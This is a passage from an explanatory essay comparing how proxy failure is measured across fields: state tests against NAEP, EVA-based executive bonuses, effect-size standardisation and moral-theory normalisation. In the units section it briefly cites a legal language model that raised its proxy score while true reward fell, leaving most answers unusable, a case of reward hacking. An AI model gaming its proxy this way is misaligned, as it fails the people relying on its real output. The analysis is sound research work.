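If true NAEP trends are normally distributed, an error of 1.54 SDs would make a state with average progress appear to be improving faster than about 94% of states. Whether the gap is trivial or enormous depends on the question being asked. Student SDs are the right unit for a parent who wants to know how much more students have learned. The spread of state trends is a better guide for an official who wants to know whether her state is improving unusually fast, and comparing her state's own test results with other states' NAEP trends would badly mislead her.

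The formula for a standardised gap divides each change by that measure's own SD, which can also be taken as the SD of the states' true trends. The gap is then 0.29 since 2009 and 0.73 since 2015, whereas in student SDs it was almost the same for both periods. It appears more than twice as large since 2015 mainly because the average NAEP change went from slightly positive to slightly negative, and dividing by the small NAEP SD magnifies that difference.

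The same classroom results can give different numbers under different conversions, so comparisons with other fields have to account for which conversion produced a "0.05 SD" from education. The 0.06 SD rise in the Twitter audit looks about the same size, but it was a change in the reference alone, divided by the spread of users' average answers.

### A biased test can still be informative

State tests exaggerate average progress, but they still contain information about which states are improving. *Two Watches* includes an estimate that predicts a state's NAEP trend from its own test alone. It starts with the average NAEP change and adds a fraction of the state's above-average gain on its own test. Since 2015 that fraction has been about 0.22, so if a state beat the average by 0.10 SD on its own test, the estimate would put its NAEP change about 0.022 SD above average.

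The typical error of this prediction is 0.025 SD, compared with 0.046 for the state's actual NAEP result and 0.087 for its unadjusted state result. Subtracting the bias from the state result reduces the error only to 0.072, because the gap differs from state to state.

Much of the advantage over NAEP comes from staying close to the average, though. Someone who ignored the state test and guessed the average NAEP change for every state would have a typical error of about 0.032, already below 0.046. The state test accounts for the remaining improvement, from 0.032 to 0.025. Someone also still has to run NAEP from time to time to find the average to start from and the fraction to use.

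### What else could explain the gap

In the simulated environments, the experimenter knew that optimising the proxy had caused any divergence, because she had done the optimising. Nobody studying schools has that knowledge, and reardon and colleagues describe the gap without attributing it to a cause.

Gains on state tests may exceed gains on NAEP without being inflated, because state tests follow the state's curriculum more closely and students may be learning things that NAEP leaves out. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) examined individual questions on TAAS and NAEP and found that differences in skills and format explained the larger TAAS gains in grade 4, but not in grade 8. Even where content explains the gap, the gains may still be inflated if teachers reallocated time to the tested skills from other skills that matter. Klein and colleagues doubted that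 "reading" and "math" could be so different in Texas from the rest of the country.

In the recent data, mismatched content seems to play a limited role in the gap between state test and NAEP gains. Since 2009, the true correlation between state and NAEP trends has been about 0.6 in mathematics and under 0.4 in reading, perhaps because some states test writing together with reading. If mismatched content were the main source of the gap, the gap should be clearly larger in reading. It was only slightly larger, at 0.046 and 0.050 SD in the two grades, compared with 0.040 and 0.044 SD in mathematics.

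Motivation could also explain the gap, as students have no reason to try hard on NAEP. Klein and colleagues reply that any lack of effort should be about the same each year and so should cancel when one year is subtracted from another. Koretz and Béguin agree that this problem affects trends less than it affects single-year comparisons, but they think it can still affect trends. If students' effort on NAEP declined over the years, the gap would grow even without any inflation on the state test.

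Changes in who takes the audit test can also distort its results. In Kentucky, the share of students excluded from the NAEP reading test because of disabilities or limited English rose from 3.9% in 1994 to 8.9% in 1998, which could have raised the average by itself. Wise used students' KIRIS scores to estimate the effect, and Education Week (1999) reported that the NAEP gain remained "clearly significant" even in the worst case. That is reassuring about Kentucky, but the estimate used the rewarded test to check the audit test. In Texas, exclusions of students with disabilities also increased, which would have inflated the NAEP gains and made the gap with TAAS look smaller than it was.

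### Phelps's objection

*The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) blames score inflation on lax test security, not high stakes. The title refers to a 1987 finding by John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, that elementary students in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. School districts bought these tests and gave them without outside supervision. Staff could look at the questions beforehand, allow extra time and reuse the same version year after year. Phelps points out that all but one of the tests carried no official consequences, although administrators liked to announce good results.

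The evidence is good that scores can inflate without formal stakes, but weaker that stakes make no difference. Phelps measured inflation by how many percentage points a state's results were above the 50th percentile. States with high-stakes tests had less inflation (6.1 points) than states without them (12.2). When he used NAEP scores to adjust for some states having stronger students, the order reversed, to 11.4 points with high stakes and 8.2 without, though the difference was not statistically significant. He calls the method rough, and half the states lacked the data for it.

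His case for security rests on a smaller difference in the same data. Inflation was 10.6 points in states with lax security, 9.7 with moderate security and 8.9 with tight security, a range of 1.7 points compared with 3.2 for stakes. Security and stakes were also correlated. Eight of the ten states with tight security had high-stakes tests, compared with four of the 19 with lax security. If tight security reduces inflation, high-stakes states should have had less of it, but the adjusted figures suggest they had more.

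Phelps also argues that coaching hardly works. He cites a review of 21 studies of preparation for the SAT, a college admission test, which found average effects of 0.09 SD on the verbal section and 0.16 SD on mathematics, and he calls this "virtually nothing". Yet both effects are larger than the state-test gap of 0.05 SD, so effects of this size would be more than enough to produce it. The comparison is loose, because a commercial course for individual applicants is unlike two years of teaching across a whole state.

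Finally, he cites studies in which students did better on low-stakes tests in places that had a graduation exam. In one, eighth graders scored 0.29 to 0.38 SD higher on NAEP reading. If the exams caused the difference, stakes can produce real learning. Stakes could still inflate state test scores, because NAEP scores can rise while state scores rise more, as happened in Texas.

His strongest point is that the comparison lacked controls. Teachers gave TAAS to their own students, whereas trained consultants gave NAEP, so the two tests differed in security as well as in stakes. The Nonpartisan Education Review, which published his article, similarly complains that a 2016 study did not control for how the tests were given or what they covered. But security and stakes aren't really competing explanations, because lax security makes cheating possible and higher stakes give people more reason to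 do it. A gap between two tests will include the effects of cheating, coaching and reallocation, and its size can't show how much each contributed.

Koretz and Béguin propose narrowing this down by putting audit questions inside the state test. Students would answer both kinds of question in the same sitting, with the same motivation and supervision, and researchers could sometimes place both on one scale. Some audit questions would cover topics the test usually leaves out, to help detect reallocation. Others would cover the usual topics in an unfamiliar style, to help detect coaching.

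## Executive pay: whether a measure stops tracking firm value once it is rewarded

Researchers who study executive pay check whether an accounting measure tracks the value of the firm less closely after executives' pay starts to depend on it. This index differs from the one used by researchers who study schools, who compare gains on two measures.

Shareholders want the firm to become more valuable, but nobody can observe how much of its value a particular executive created. Boards therefore base bonuses on proxies such as earnings. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives the example of the food company H.J. Heinz, where division managers got a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady earnings growth by adjusting the timing of shipments to customers and paying for services before receiving them.

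### Baker's angle

Accounting researchers have often judged a measure by how well it correlates with firm value. Baker (2002) thinks that correlating accounting figures with share prices is "measuring the wrong thing". *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* instead describes a measure by its distortion and risk. A measure has no distortion if effort affects the measure and firm value in the same way.

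Gibbons works through a version of the argument with two kinds of effort, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The manager's contribution to firm value is $y$ and her measured performance is $p$:

$$y = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2 + \varepsilon \qquad p = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2 + \phi$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon$ and $\phi$ stand for events outside her control. The pair $f = (f_1, f_2)$ gives the mix of effort that raises firm value fastest, and $g = (g_1, g_2)$ gives the mix that raises the measure fastest. Baker's index of distortion is based on the angle $\theta$ between them:

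$$\cos\theta = \frac{f_1g_1 + f_2g_2}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

Suppose a manager can cut waste or develop new products, and each unit of effort on either adds 1 to firm value, so $f = (1, 1)$. This year's earnings respond only to cutting waste, so $g = (1, 0)$, and the angle between $f$ and $g$ is 45 degrees.

The manager receives a bonus of $b$ for each unit of measured performance, and effort costs her $\tfrac12 a_1^2 + \tfrac12 a_2^2$. Her best choice is $a_1 = bg_1$ and $a_2 = bg_2$, so the bonus rate determines how hard she works and the measure determines what she works on. The rate that creates the most value after subtracting the cost of effort is

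$$b^* = \frac{\lVert f\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\cos\theta$$

*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that if the manager doesn't mind risk, this rate yields a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the surplus the firm could get by rewarding value directly. At 45 degrees the share is half. If developing products also lowered this year's earnings by 1 per unit of effort, $g$ would be $(1, -1)$ and the angle would be 90 degrees. Any bonus would then make the manager cut product development as much as she cut waste, and the best bonus rate would be zero.

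Baker's angle is closely related to the projected angle in reinforcement learning, and neither depends on units. Reporting earnings in thousands instead of millions makes $g$ a thousand times longer and the best bonus rate a thousand times smaller, but the angle stays the same. However, the surplus lost at a given angle depends on the cost of effort. In Budde's example, $\cos^2\theta$ is 0.5, but the firm can get 75% of the surplus because work on one task lowers the cost of work on the other.

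Correlation is a poor substitute for the angle because noise can strengthen or weaken the correlation without changing the angle. Earnings and share prices both tend to fall in a recession, so they could correlate strongly even in the 90-degree case, where paying for earnings achieves nothing. A measure that responds to effort exactly as firm value does could correlate weakly with value if it contains enough unrelated noise. Such noise makes the manager's pay riskier, which is why Baker treats risk separately, but it doesn't lead the manager to work on the wrong tasks.

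### The Courty–Marschke test

Calculating Baker's angle for a real executive requires knowing how every kind of effort affects firm value. In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Courty and Marschke (2008) instead look for the consequences of distortion by comparing a measure's correlation with the organisation's goal before and after the organisation starts to reward the measure. If the correlation falls, they conclude that the measure is distorted.

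Before a measure is rewarded, people have little reason to use easy ways of raising it, so a distortion can go unnoticed. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Sloof and van Praag, 2014), which applies a test for such distortions to executive pay, gives the example of client satisfaction. Client satisfaction may be a good sign of what a salesperson contributes until her pay depends on it. She then has a reason to raise it by selling at low prices or giving products away.

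The correlation between a measure and firm value can fall without anyone harming the firm. The manager may be doing more useful work than before, but in the wrong proportions. Or she may be gaming the measure, which here means raising it through actions that reduce firm value. An earlier version of the paper, *A General Test of Gaming* (2004), treated a fall in correlation as a sign of gaming. The later test also uses the covariance, which is the correlation before dividing by the two standard deviations, to tell the two cases apart.

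Useful effort moves the measure and firm value in the same direction, so more of it should raise their covariance, even if the manager divides it badly between tasks. Gaming moves them in opposite directions and lowers the covariance. Courty and Marschke therefore treat a fall in covariance as a sign of gaming. They assume that overall incentives have not weakened, since weaker incentives could also lower the covariance by reducing useful effort.

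For example, suppose that before the bonus the measure has an SD of 4, firm value has an SD of 1, and their covariance is 2, so the correlation is 0.5. After the bonus, the measure's SD rises to 10 and the covariance rises to 3, while firm value's SD stays at 1. The correlation falls to 0.3, which indicates distortion but not gaming. If the covariance had fallen to 1, the test would have indicated both.

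Courty and Marschke applied the test to agencies in an American job-training programme and found evidence consistent with distortion. Sloof and van Praag describe this evidence as weak support.

### Economic Value Added

The measure that Sloof and van Praag tested is based on Economic Value Added (EVA), which the consulting firm Stern Stewart & Co. developed and trademarked in the 1980s. EVA is a version of residual income, the operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital that the firm uses:

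$$\text{Residual income} = \text{profit} - \text{cost of capital} \times \text{capital employed}$$

The cost of capital is the average return that shareholders and lenders require. At 10%, a firm with a profit of \$120 million and capital of \$1,000 million has a residual income of \$20 million. If profit rises to \$130 million the next year and capital to \$1,050 million, residual income is \$25 million. Stern Stewart recommended basing bonuses on the increase, here \$5 million, so that executives would not get large bonuses just because their companies were large.

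Stern Stewart also adjusts the accounts, for example by spreading research spending over several years. Sloof and van Praag left out these adjustments, partly because they were unavailable for years before 1990. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.90 between EVA with and without the adjustments. Sloof and van Praag also applied a cost of capital of 10% to every firm, and rates of 8% and 12% gave comparable results.

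The reference objective was relative total shareholder return, which is the return on a company's shares over a year, including dividends, relative to the return on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Sloof and van Praag chose a percentage return because larger companies have larger dollar gains, and they used the index to remove some of the effect of general economic conditions.

They found 67 companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had introduced EVA into board members' pay, mostly in the mid-1990s. At 71% of them, EVA was the only measure in the short-term bonus plan. They matched each adopter with a control company of similar size in the same industry that used no such measure, pairing Coca-Cola with PepsiCo and Best Buy with Circuit City. Some matches were looser. For example, they paired Whirlpool, which makes household appliances, with Centex, a homebuilder.

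For each firm, Sloof and van Praag calculated the correlation between the yearly change in EVA and the shareholder return over the eight years before adoption, and again over the eight years after. They repeated this with ten-year windows. Only 34 pairs had enough data. A single firm's correlation is very imprecise, since eight years of unrelated figures would typically produce a correlation of about 0.38, positive or negative. Averaging over 34 firms reduces this error to about 0.065.

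The final index is a difference-in-differences, the change among adopters minus the change among controls. Subtracting the controls' change is meant to remove anything that affected both groups, such as a change in how share prices responded to profits. The p-values below are one-sided, so only a fall in correlation counts as evidence against chance.

| Matching | Window | Adopters | Controls | Difference-in-differences | p-value |
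|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and size | 8 years | 0.295 → 0.070 | 0.012 → 0.104 | −0.317 | 0.006 |
| Industry and size | 10 years | 0.272 → 0.080 | 0.057 → 0.106 | −0.241 | 0.025 |
| Prior correlation | 8 years | 0.232 → 0.006 | 0.236 → 0.173 | −0.164 | 0.029 |
| Prior correlation | 10 years | 0.260 → 0.049 | 0.263 → 0.144 | −0.093 | 0.135 |

### Regression to the mean

The top row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks that EVA stopped tracking firm value once boards rewarded it, because the two groups already differed beforehand. The average correlation was then 0.295 among adopters and 0.012 among controls. Firms were more likely to adopt EVA if it had tracked their returns well, and some of that good fit was probably luck.

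If firms adopted EVA after a run of years in which it happened to match their returns, the correlation would probably have fallen even if executives had not changed their behaviour. This is regression to the mean. Similarly, the student with the best mark in a class usually does a little worse on the next test, even if she has learned just as much, because her first mark probably included some good luck, which tends not to last.

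Sloof and van Praag therefore built a second set of 31 pairs, in which the correlations of the two firms in each pair differed by no more than 0.1 before adoption. The new control firms never introduced an EVA bonus, but their correlation also fell, from 0.236 to 0.173. The difference-in-differences estimate shrank from −0.317 to −0.164. The fall among adopters was almost the same in both comparisons (0.225 and 0.226), so nearly all of the reduction came from changing the control firms.

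The evidence is weaker with ten-year windows. The correlation fell by 0.211 for adopters and 0.119 for controls, and the difference is not statistically significant. Even the eight-year result would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test, which doubles the p-value to about 0.058.

The second comparison may also overcorrect. Sloof and van Praag had to drop adopters with very high correlations and controls with very low ones to make the groups match. This left adopters whose correlations were somewhat low for adopters, and controls whose correlations were unusually high for controls and so were likely to fall. If EVA suited the adopting firms better, then without the bonus their correlation should have held up better than the controls' did, and −0.164 understates how much the bonus lowered it.

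### The same firms on the covariance scale

Correlation divides by the spread of both measures, so it does not reflect changes in how widely they vary. Covariance does, and it gives a different result for the control firms. The figures below are for the eight-year windows.

| Firms | Correlation | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters, matched on industry and size | 0.295 → 0.070 | 1.707 → 0.929 |
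| Their controls | 0.012 → 0.104 | 1.042 → 4.293 |
| Adopters, matched on prior correlation | 0.232 → 0.006 | 0.726 → −0.148 |
| Their controls | 0.236 → 0.173 | 2.737 → 5.789 |

With matching on industry and size, the difference-in-differences in covariance is −4.029, of which 0.778 is a fall among adopters and 3.251 (81%) is a rise among controls. The controls account for 77% to 86% of the difference in all four versions of the comparison. The fall among adopters is not statistically significant by itself in either eight-year comparison (p = 0.289 and 0.254).

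In the bottom row, EVA and returns became less correlated while their covariance more than doubled. For a single firm with a positive covariance, this can happen only if EVA or returns started to vary more. In an average over many firms, it can also happen because EVA is an amount of money, so a large company can affect the average covariance far more than a small one, while the average correlation gives every firm equal weight.

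Sloof and van Praag conclude that executives gamed EVA, because the covariance fell significantly among adopters relative to controls. This follows only if, without the bonus, the adopters' covariance would have risen about as much as the controls' did. Sloof and van Praag don't explain why the controls' covariance rose. A similar rise among adopters is plausible if the cause affected the whole market, such as larger swings in share prices around 2000. It is much less plausible if a few large control companies produced most of the rise.

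The result also depends on whether one expects the adopters' covariance to grow by the same amount as the controls' or by the same proportion. If by the same amount, the adopters' shortfall is about 4 in both comparisons. If by the same proportion, it is 6.1 when firms are matched on industry and size and 1.7 when they are matched on prior correlation.

The further assumption that overall incentives did not weaken seems reasonable. Sloof and van Praag cite work by the economist Kevin Murphy showing that variable pay made up a growing share of American executives' pay between 1992 and 2011. But his figures cover listed companies in general, not the adopting firms specifically.

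Covariance can't serve as a common scale across domains because its units are those of the proxy multiplied by those of the reference, so it fails the invariance test. The gaming test avoids this problem because it uses only the direction of the change, which is the same in any currency unit. But dividing each firm's EVA by its capital before averaging could reverse that direction, since large companies would then count for less.

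### Comparing one pay measure with another

Sloof and van Praag's test was designed to detect distortion in one measure, EVA, so it can't show whether EVA is less distorted than the alternatives. It also can't show how much value shareholders lost to the distortion. Sloof and van Praag don't claim that EVA is a bad basis for bonuses, and they call for a way to compare distortion across performance measures. The comparison problem is therefore unsolved even within executive pay, where all the measures are supposed to serve the same goal.

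Comparing measures by their change in correlation can mislead when they start at different values. A measure that starts at 0.295 can lose only 0.295 before its correlation reaches zero, while one that starts at 0.9 can lose 0.4 and still track firm value fairly well. Ranking the two by their loss would make the better measure look worse. The loss can instead be expressed as a proportion of the starting correlation, which for EVA was about three-quarters by the adopters' average. But a proportional loss has the same problem as the ratios in the school studies when the starting value is close to zero.

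The damage may also depend on who the executive is. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) models firms that can measure some of their goals well and others poorly. In the model, these firms do best by hiring managers biased towards the poorly measured goals and strongly rewarding performance on the well-measured ones. This could explain why companies with environmental and social commitments often hire chief executives who care about those commitments, yet tie little of the executives' pay to them. If so, a measure with a wide angle could do little harm under one executive and a lot under another.

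### Shareholder return as a stand-in for firm value

Shareholder return has one clear advantage as a reference for a yearly profit measure, which is that a share price should reflect the profits investors expect in future years as well as this year's. An executive who cancels a promising project to improve this year's EVA should therefore see the share price fall, if investors understand what she has done. Sloof and van Praag suspect that this kind of short-termism explains part of the distortion. They cite a 1997 study by Wallace, who found that companies with bonuses based on this kind of measure sold more assets and made fewer new investments than others. But Wallace could not easily establish whether these changes reduced firm value, since some of the forgone investments may have been wasteful.

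A year's stock return measures how much the firm's prospects changed relative to what investors expected. If investors believed an EVA bonus would improve a company, they could have bid up its shares when they heard about it. Later increases in EVA would then move the price little, and the correlation would fall even though the executives had created real value. Sloof and van Praag left the year of adoption out of both windows, so they would have missed any price rise that year. The control firms don't correct for this, because they had no new bonus to announce.

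Gaming that deceives investors has the opposite effect. If executives report some of next year's profit this year and investors believe the figures, EVA and the share price rise together and the correlation may increase. Successful deception would then count as evidence under the test that the measure works well.

Executives' holdings of company shares also grew during this period, so their wealth depended increasingly on share prices. Shareholder return was therefore under optimisation pressure too, unlike the audit tests in education. Other fields have reference measures that are harder for the people being evaluated to influence. Researchers could check the results of job-training agencies against randomised trials, for example, and Heckman, Heinrich and Smith's *The Performance of Performance Standards* found that short-run measures were weakly and sometimes perversely related to long-run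 impacts.

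## Units, ranges and baseline variance

Most of the numbers that the five fields report for proxy failure are decimals below 1, which can make them look as if they could be ranked against each other. The table gives one headline figure from each field.

| Case | Index | Unit | Divisor | Population behind the divisor | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environments | Normalised drop height | Share of the attainable range | Best return minus worst | All possible policies | Average drop of about 0.01 to 0.03 |
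| Legal language model | Regret gap | Points on the proxy score | SD of each feature in the score | The model's responses at the baseline | 1.10 |
| Twitter | Change in wish to see political tweets | SDs | SD of users' average answers | Participants reading a chronological feed | −0.18 |
| State school tests | State gain minus NAEP gain, since 2015 | SDs | SD of students' scores | Students in the first year of each period | 0.049 per two years |
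| EVA bonuses | Change in correlation relative to matched firms | None | Product of the SDs of EVA changes and share returns | Eight years of a single firm | −0.164 |

The failure figures for the legal model, the state tests and EVA can't be compared yet, because one is in points on a home-made score, one is in SDs and one is a loss of correlation. The legal model's figure is about 22 times that of the state tests, and EVA's is about three times that of the state tests, but these ratios don't yet show how much worse either one failed.

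### Which figures convert

The Twitter figure is the easiest to convert. A fall of 0.18 SD is about 0.065 points on an answer scale from −1 to 1, or about 3% of the scale's width. The drops in the simulated environments are a similar 1% to 3%, but as shares of the distance between the best and worst possible policies. The equivalent for Twitter is the distance between the best and worst feeds it could have shown, and nobody has measured the worst. The simulated drops are also measured from the peak, while the Twitter drop is measured from the chronological feed.

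The legal model's regret gap can be roughly converted into a standardised gap. The model's proxy is a weighted sum of three features, with a baseline SD of 1.26 if the features are uncorrelated and 2.0 if they are perfectly correlated. The proxy rose by about 2.2 points during training, or between 1.1 and 1.75 SDs. The true reward fell by about 0.07 SD, so the standardised gap is between 1.2 and 1.8 SDs.

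The gap for state tests is already standardised, which makes this comparison the closest match in the table. The legal model's gap is at least 24 times as large as the school gap, but its SD measures the spread of one model's responses, while the school SD measures the spread across all tested students in a state. The two systems were also under different optimisation pressure, and the ranking of two systems can reverse as pressure grows.

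EVA can't be included in this comparison without more data. Converting a change in correlation into a standardised gap requires knowing how much EVA and share returns rose on average, and Sloof and van Praag's test doesn't use averages. The legal model's result can be converted into a change in correlation, but its correlation stayed near zero throughout training, so the change is about zero. EVA is therefore the worse failure by that index, which is odd because the legal model stopped giving a usable answer to about nine questions in ten.

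For the simulated environments, the missing number is the SD of true reward under the random starting policy, which is easy to calculate when an environment has only a few hundred states. For school tests, calculating a share of the attainable range would require knowing the best and worst average scores a state could reach in two years, and nobody knows these.

### Unit-free indices can disagree

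The regret gap fails the invariance test because doubling all three weights in the legal model's proxy would double the gap but leave the same responses at the top. The other four figures in the table pass because changing the unit or zero point doesn't affect them.

Passing doesn't determine which index to use. Domains A and B in the worked example tied when measured as shares of the range but not when measured in SDs, and percentiles can also give a different result from SDs. Suppose a bank and a gym survey their customers' satisfaction before and after they start to optimise a proxy. The bank's scale runs from 0 to 100. At baseline, 98% of its customers have scores spread evenly between 48 and 52, 1% score 5 and 1% score 95. Afterwards, every score is 5 points lower. The gym's scale runs from 0 to 400, its scores follow a normal distribution with an SD of 10, and every score falls by 10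 points.

The percentile method calculates how often a randomly drawn customer from the later period is more satisfied than one from the earlier period. If nothing has changed, the result is 50%.

| Method | Bank | Gym | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss as a share of the range | 0.05 | 0.025 | Bank |
| Loss in baseline SDs | 0.77 | 1.0 | Gym |
| Chance that a later score beats an earlier one | 2% | 24% | Bank |

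Renumbering either survey in equal steps would not change any entry, and every entry is correct. The bank lost a larger share of the satisfaction it could have lost, while the gym lost more relative to the SD of its customers' scores. Almost all of the bank's current customers are less satisfied than almost all of its earlier ones were, while the gym's earlier and current distributions still overlap a good deal.

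Choosing among unit-free indices therefore means deciding what kind of loss matters, and arithmetic can't make that decision.

### Narrow baselines inflate the index

A standardised index is a change divided by a spread, so it doubles when the spread halves. If satisfaction with a recommender system falls by 4 points and users' scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 20, the fall is 0.2 SD. If the researchers had recruited a more uniform group with an SD of 10, the same fall would have been 0.4 SD, even though neither the system nor any user would have behaved differently.

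Simpson (2017), in *The misdirection of public policy*, simulated this effect, known as range restriction, for a school. In the simulation, a new teaching method raised every student's score by the same amount, equal to 0.5 SD for the whole year group. He then divided the students into four ability sets using an earlier test that correlated 0.7 with the outcome. The same gain was about 0.65 SD when measured within the top or bottom set, and about 0.7 SD within either of the two middle sets.

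The size of the inflation follows from a short formula. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the earlier test and the outcome, and let both have a variance of 1 across the year group. If the earlier test has a variance of $v$ within one set, the variance of the outcome within that set is

$$1 - \rho^2(1 - v)$$

For a middle set, $v$ is about 0.04. With $\rho = 0.7$, the outcome's variance is 0.53, its SD is 0.73, and a gain of 0.5 equals 0.5/0.73 = 0.69 SD. For the top set, $v$ is about 0.24 and the same gain equals 0.63 SD.

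An effect size in standard deviations (SD) depends on which group's SD is used. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, cites a trial in which intensive tutoring raised mathematics scores by 0.23 SD. That figure uses the SD of the control group, whose students were fairly similar. Using the SD of national scores instead, the effect was 0.19 SD.

Range restriction can also create a gap. Suppose a proxy and its reference correlate at 0.7, and both rise by 0.2 SD across the full population, so the standardised gap is zero. Researchers then sample only the top quarter on the proxy. This reduces the proxy's SD to 0.49 of its original value, but the reference's SD only to 0.79, because the selection affects the reference indirectly. The same two rises are now 0.41 and 0.25 SD, and the gap is 0.15, three times the gap for state tests. A platform could have this problem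 if it samples only posts that its ranking has already selected.

### Error, averaging and outliers

Measurement error usually makes a standardised change look smaller. Random error increases the spread of observed scores, so a change measured in observed SDs equals the same change measured in error-free SDs multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Kraft cites research in which error accounted for 17% of the variance in test scores but 84% of the variance in students' gains between tests. A change of 1 error-free SD would appear as 0.91 SD for scores and 0.40 SD for gains.

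A proxy and its reference can have very different amounts of measurement error. Platforms count clicks almost perfectly, while a survey answer partly depends on the user's mood. If the proxy's reliability is 0.9 and the reference's is 0.5, and both truly rise by 0.4 SD, the observed rises are 0.38 and 0.28 SD. The gap of about 0.1 SD comes entirely from the survey's greater noise.

Averaging has the opposite effect because averages vary less than the scores that go into them. Kraft expects effects to be about 1.5 to 3 times larger when researchers divide by the SD of school averages, or of students' gains, instead of the SD of students' scores. The difference was more extreme for the state-test gap, which was 0.049 when measured in student SDs and 1.54 when measured in SDs of states' NAEP trends.

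The number of questions also affects the effect size. Simpson points out that a test with four times as many fully independent questions would double the effect size, because the difference in total marks grows fourfold while the SD only doubles. Real questions overlap, so the increase is smaller. Adding tweets would also have increased the effect size in the Twitter audit, which divided by the SD of users' average answers. If each average covered ten tweets, collecting twenty would have cancelled out more of the variation between tweets and reduced the SD from 0.36 to about 0.33. The effect size would then have been about −0.20 instead of −0.18, with the same users and algorithm.

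Kraft recommends dividing by the student-level standard deviation whenever possible, even if the programme or the analysis is at school level. That works in education because every study has students in it. The five cases here share no such unit. Their divisors describe policies, a model's responses, Twitter users, schoolchildren and the years in a company's history.

Outliers can also inflate the SD. In the invented bank, the 2% of customers with extreme scores account for 97% of the variance. Without them, the SD would be 1.2 instead of 6.5 and the bank's loss would be 4.3 SDs instead of 0.77, which would make the bank worse than the gym by all three methods. Heavy-tailed measures, in which a few values are far larger than the rest, often behave like this. Typical examples are view counts, follower counts and company sizes. Large companies could dominate the average covariance for EVA in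 the same way. For some heavy-tailed distributions, the theoretical variance is infinite. The SD then tends to keep growing as researchers collect more data, and any index that divides by it shrinks towards zero.

### The argument over effect sizes in education

Education researchers have argued about whether SDs make different studies comparable, because governments use such comparisons to guide spending. The Education Endowment Foundation, which the British government designated as its "what works" centre for education, publishes a toolkit that compares approaches such as feedback, homework and longer school days by their average effects in SDs. One of its purposes is to help schools spend £2.5 billion meant for disadvantaged pupils.

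Simpson argues that such rankings don't show which approaches help students most, partly because of range restriction and partly because of the choice of comparison group. He imagines a farmer who compares a fertiliser with no fertiliser. Her beans grow to 11 cm instead of 10 cm, with an SD of 1 cm, so the effect is 1 SD. Another farmer compares his fertiliser with manure. His beans also grow to 11 cm, but the manured beans reach 10.5 cm, so his effect is 0.5 SD. Her effect size is twice his, but this doesn't show that her fertiliser is twice as good.

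The choice of test also influences the effect size, because a test written for the study usually closely matches what the programme taught. Simpson cites a meta-analysis of critical thinking teaching in which the average effect was 0.24 SD on standard tests and 0.53 SD on other tests.

Simpson argues that such differences are systematic, so they do not cancel out over hundreds of studies. A researcher who studies feedback can easily choose a uniform group of students, write a closely matched test and give the comparison group no feedback at all, whereas a researcher who studies longer school days has to study whole schools as they are. Feedback could therefore rank higher even if it did no more for students. Simpson suggests that "effect clarity" would have been a better name than "effect size".

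The same bias would affect a ranking of proxy failures. An AI developer can train one model on one formula and score thousands of its responses, while education researchers depend on whatever tests the states gave. Language models could rank near the top partly because their failures are easier to isolate.

Simpson accepts comparisons between studies that share the same kind of comparison group, the same measure and the same range of participants. But researchers can then compare the raw differences, so they don't need to standardise them by dividing by an SD.

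Kraft agrees that all these features change an effect size, and he cites Simpson on comparison groups. But he thinks effect sizes are still useful if people compare each one with those from similar studies. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the usual benchmarks in the 1960s, with 0.2 SD as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. He based them on a handful of small laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. Kraft collected 1,942 effects from 747 randomised trials of education programmes that used standardised achievement tests, and found a median of 0.10 SD. He proposes calling effects below 0.05 SD small, those of 0.20 or more large, and those in between medium. In a later article, *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (2023), he notes that 36% of effects are below 0.05 SD.

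He also wants readers to consider a programme's cost and whether it would work on a large scale. A cheap programme with a modest effect can be a better use of money than an expensive one with a large effect. He counts a cost below \$500 per pupil as low and one of \$4,000 or more as high.

Kraft's approach reduces the problem but does not remove it. Even within his chosen class of trials, the median effect was 0.24 SD in studies with up to 100 students and 0.03 SD in studies with more than 2,000. He says this is partly because of publication bias and because researchers tend to test expensive programmes on small groups. He describes his benchmarks as a starting point that readers should adapt to each study.

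The state-test gap of 0.049 SD is just short of medium by those benchmarks. But the benchmarks describe how much programmes help students, not how badly tests mislead officials. Similar benchmarks for proxy failures would require hundreds of failures in each field, all measured the same way, and nobody has those outside simulations. Kraft's advice about costs is easier to transfer, because an SD doesn't measure how much harm a loss does. The same effect size could describe a slightly less welcome set of political tweets or a misjudged school system.

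### Equal say among moral theories

Philosophers face a version of this problem without even a shared physical quantity to measure. Suppose someone is unsure whether utilitarianism is right or whether lying is absolutely wrong. Under each theory, she can score her options by their "choice-worthiness", the strength of the reasons for choosing them. To weight those scores by how likely she thinks each theory is, she needs a common scale, which neither theory provides.

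In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) compare several ways to put moral theories on a common scale. One is range normalisation, which gives the best option the same score under every theory, and does the same for the worst. They reject it because of cases like Sophie's. She is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Lying is at the bottom of the absolutist scale, so range normalisation treats a lie as no better than ten billion lives of agony. The 1% chance that the absolutist theory is right then outweighs her family's lives, and so would a 0.000001% chance.

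MacAskill and colleagues prefer to rescale each theory so that its scores have the same variance across options. Suppose one theory scores half of all options 0 and half 1, which gives an SD of 0.5. Another scores 98% of options close to 0.5, 1% at 0 and 1% at 1, which gives an SD of about 0.07. Range normalisation leaves both unchanged. Equalising their variance stretches the second scale about seven times as much as the first, so a theory that divides everything into right and wrong no longer outweighs one that makes finer distinctions.

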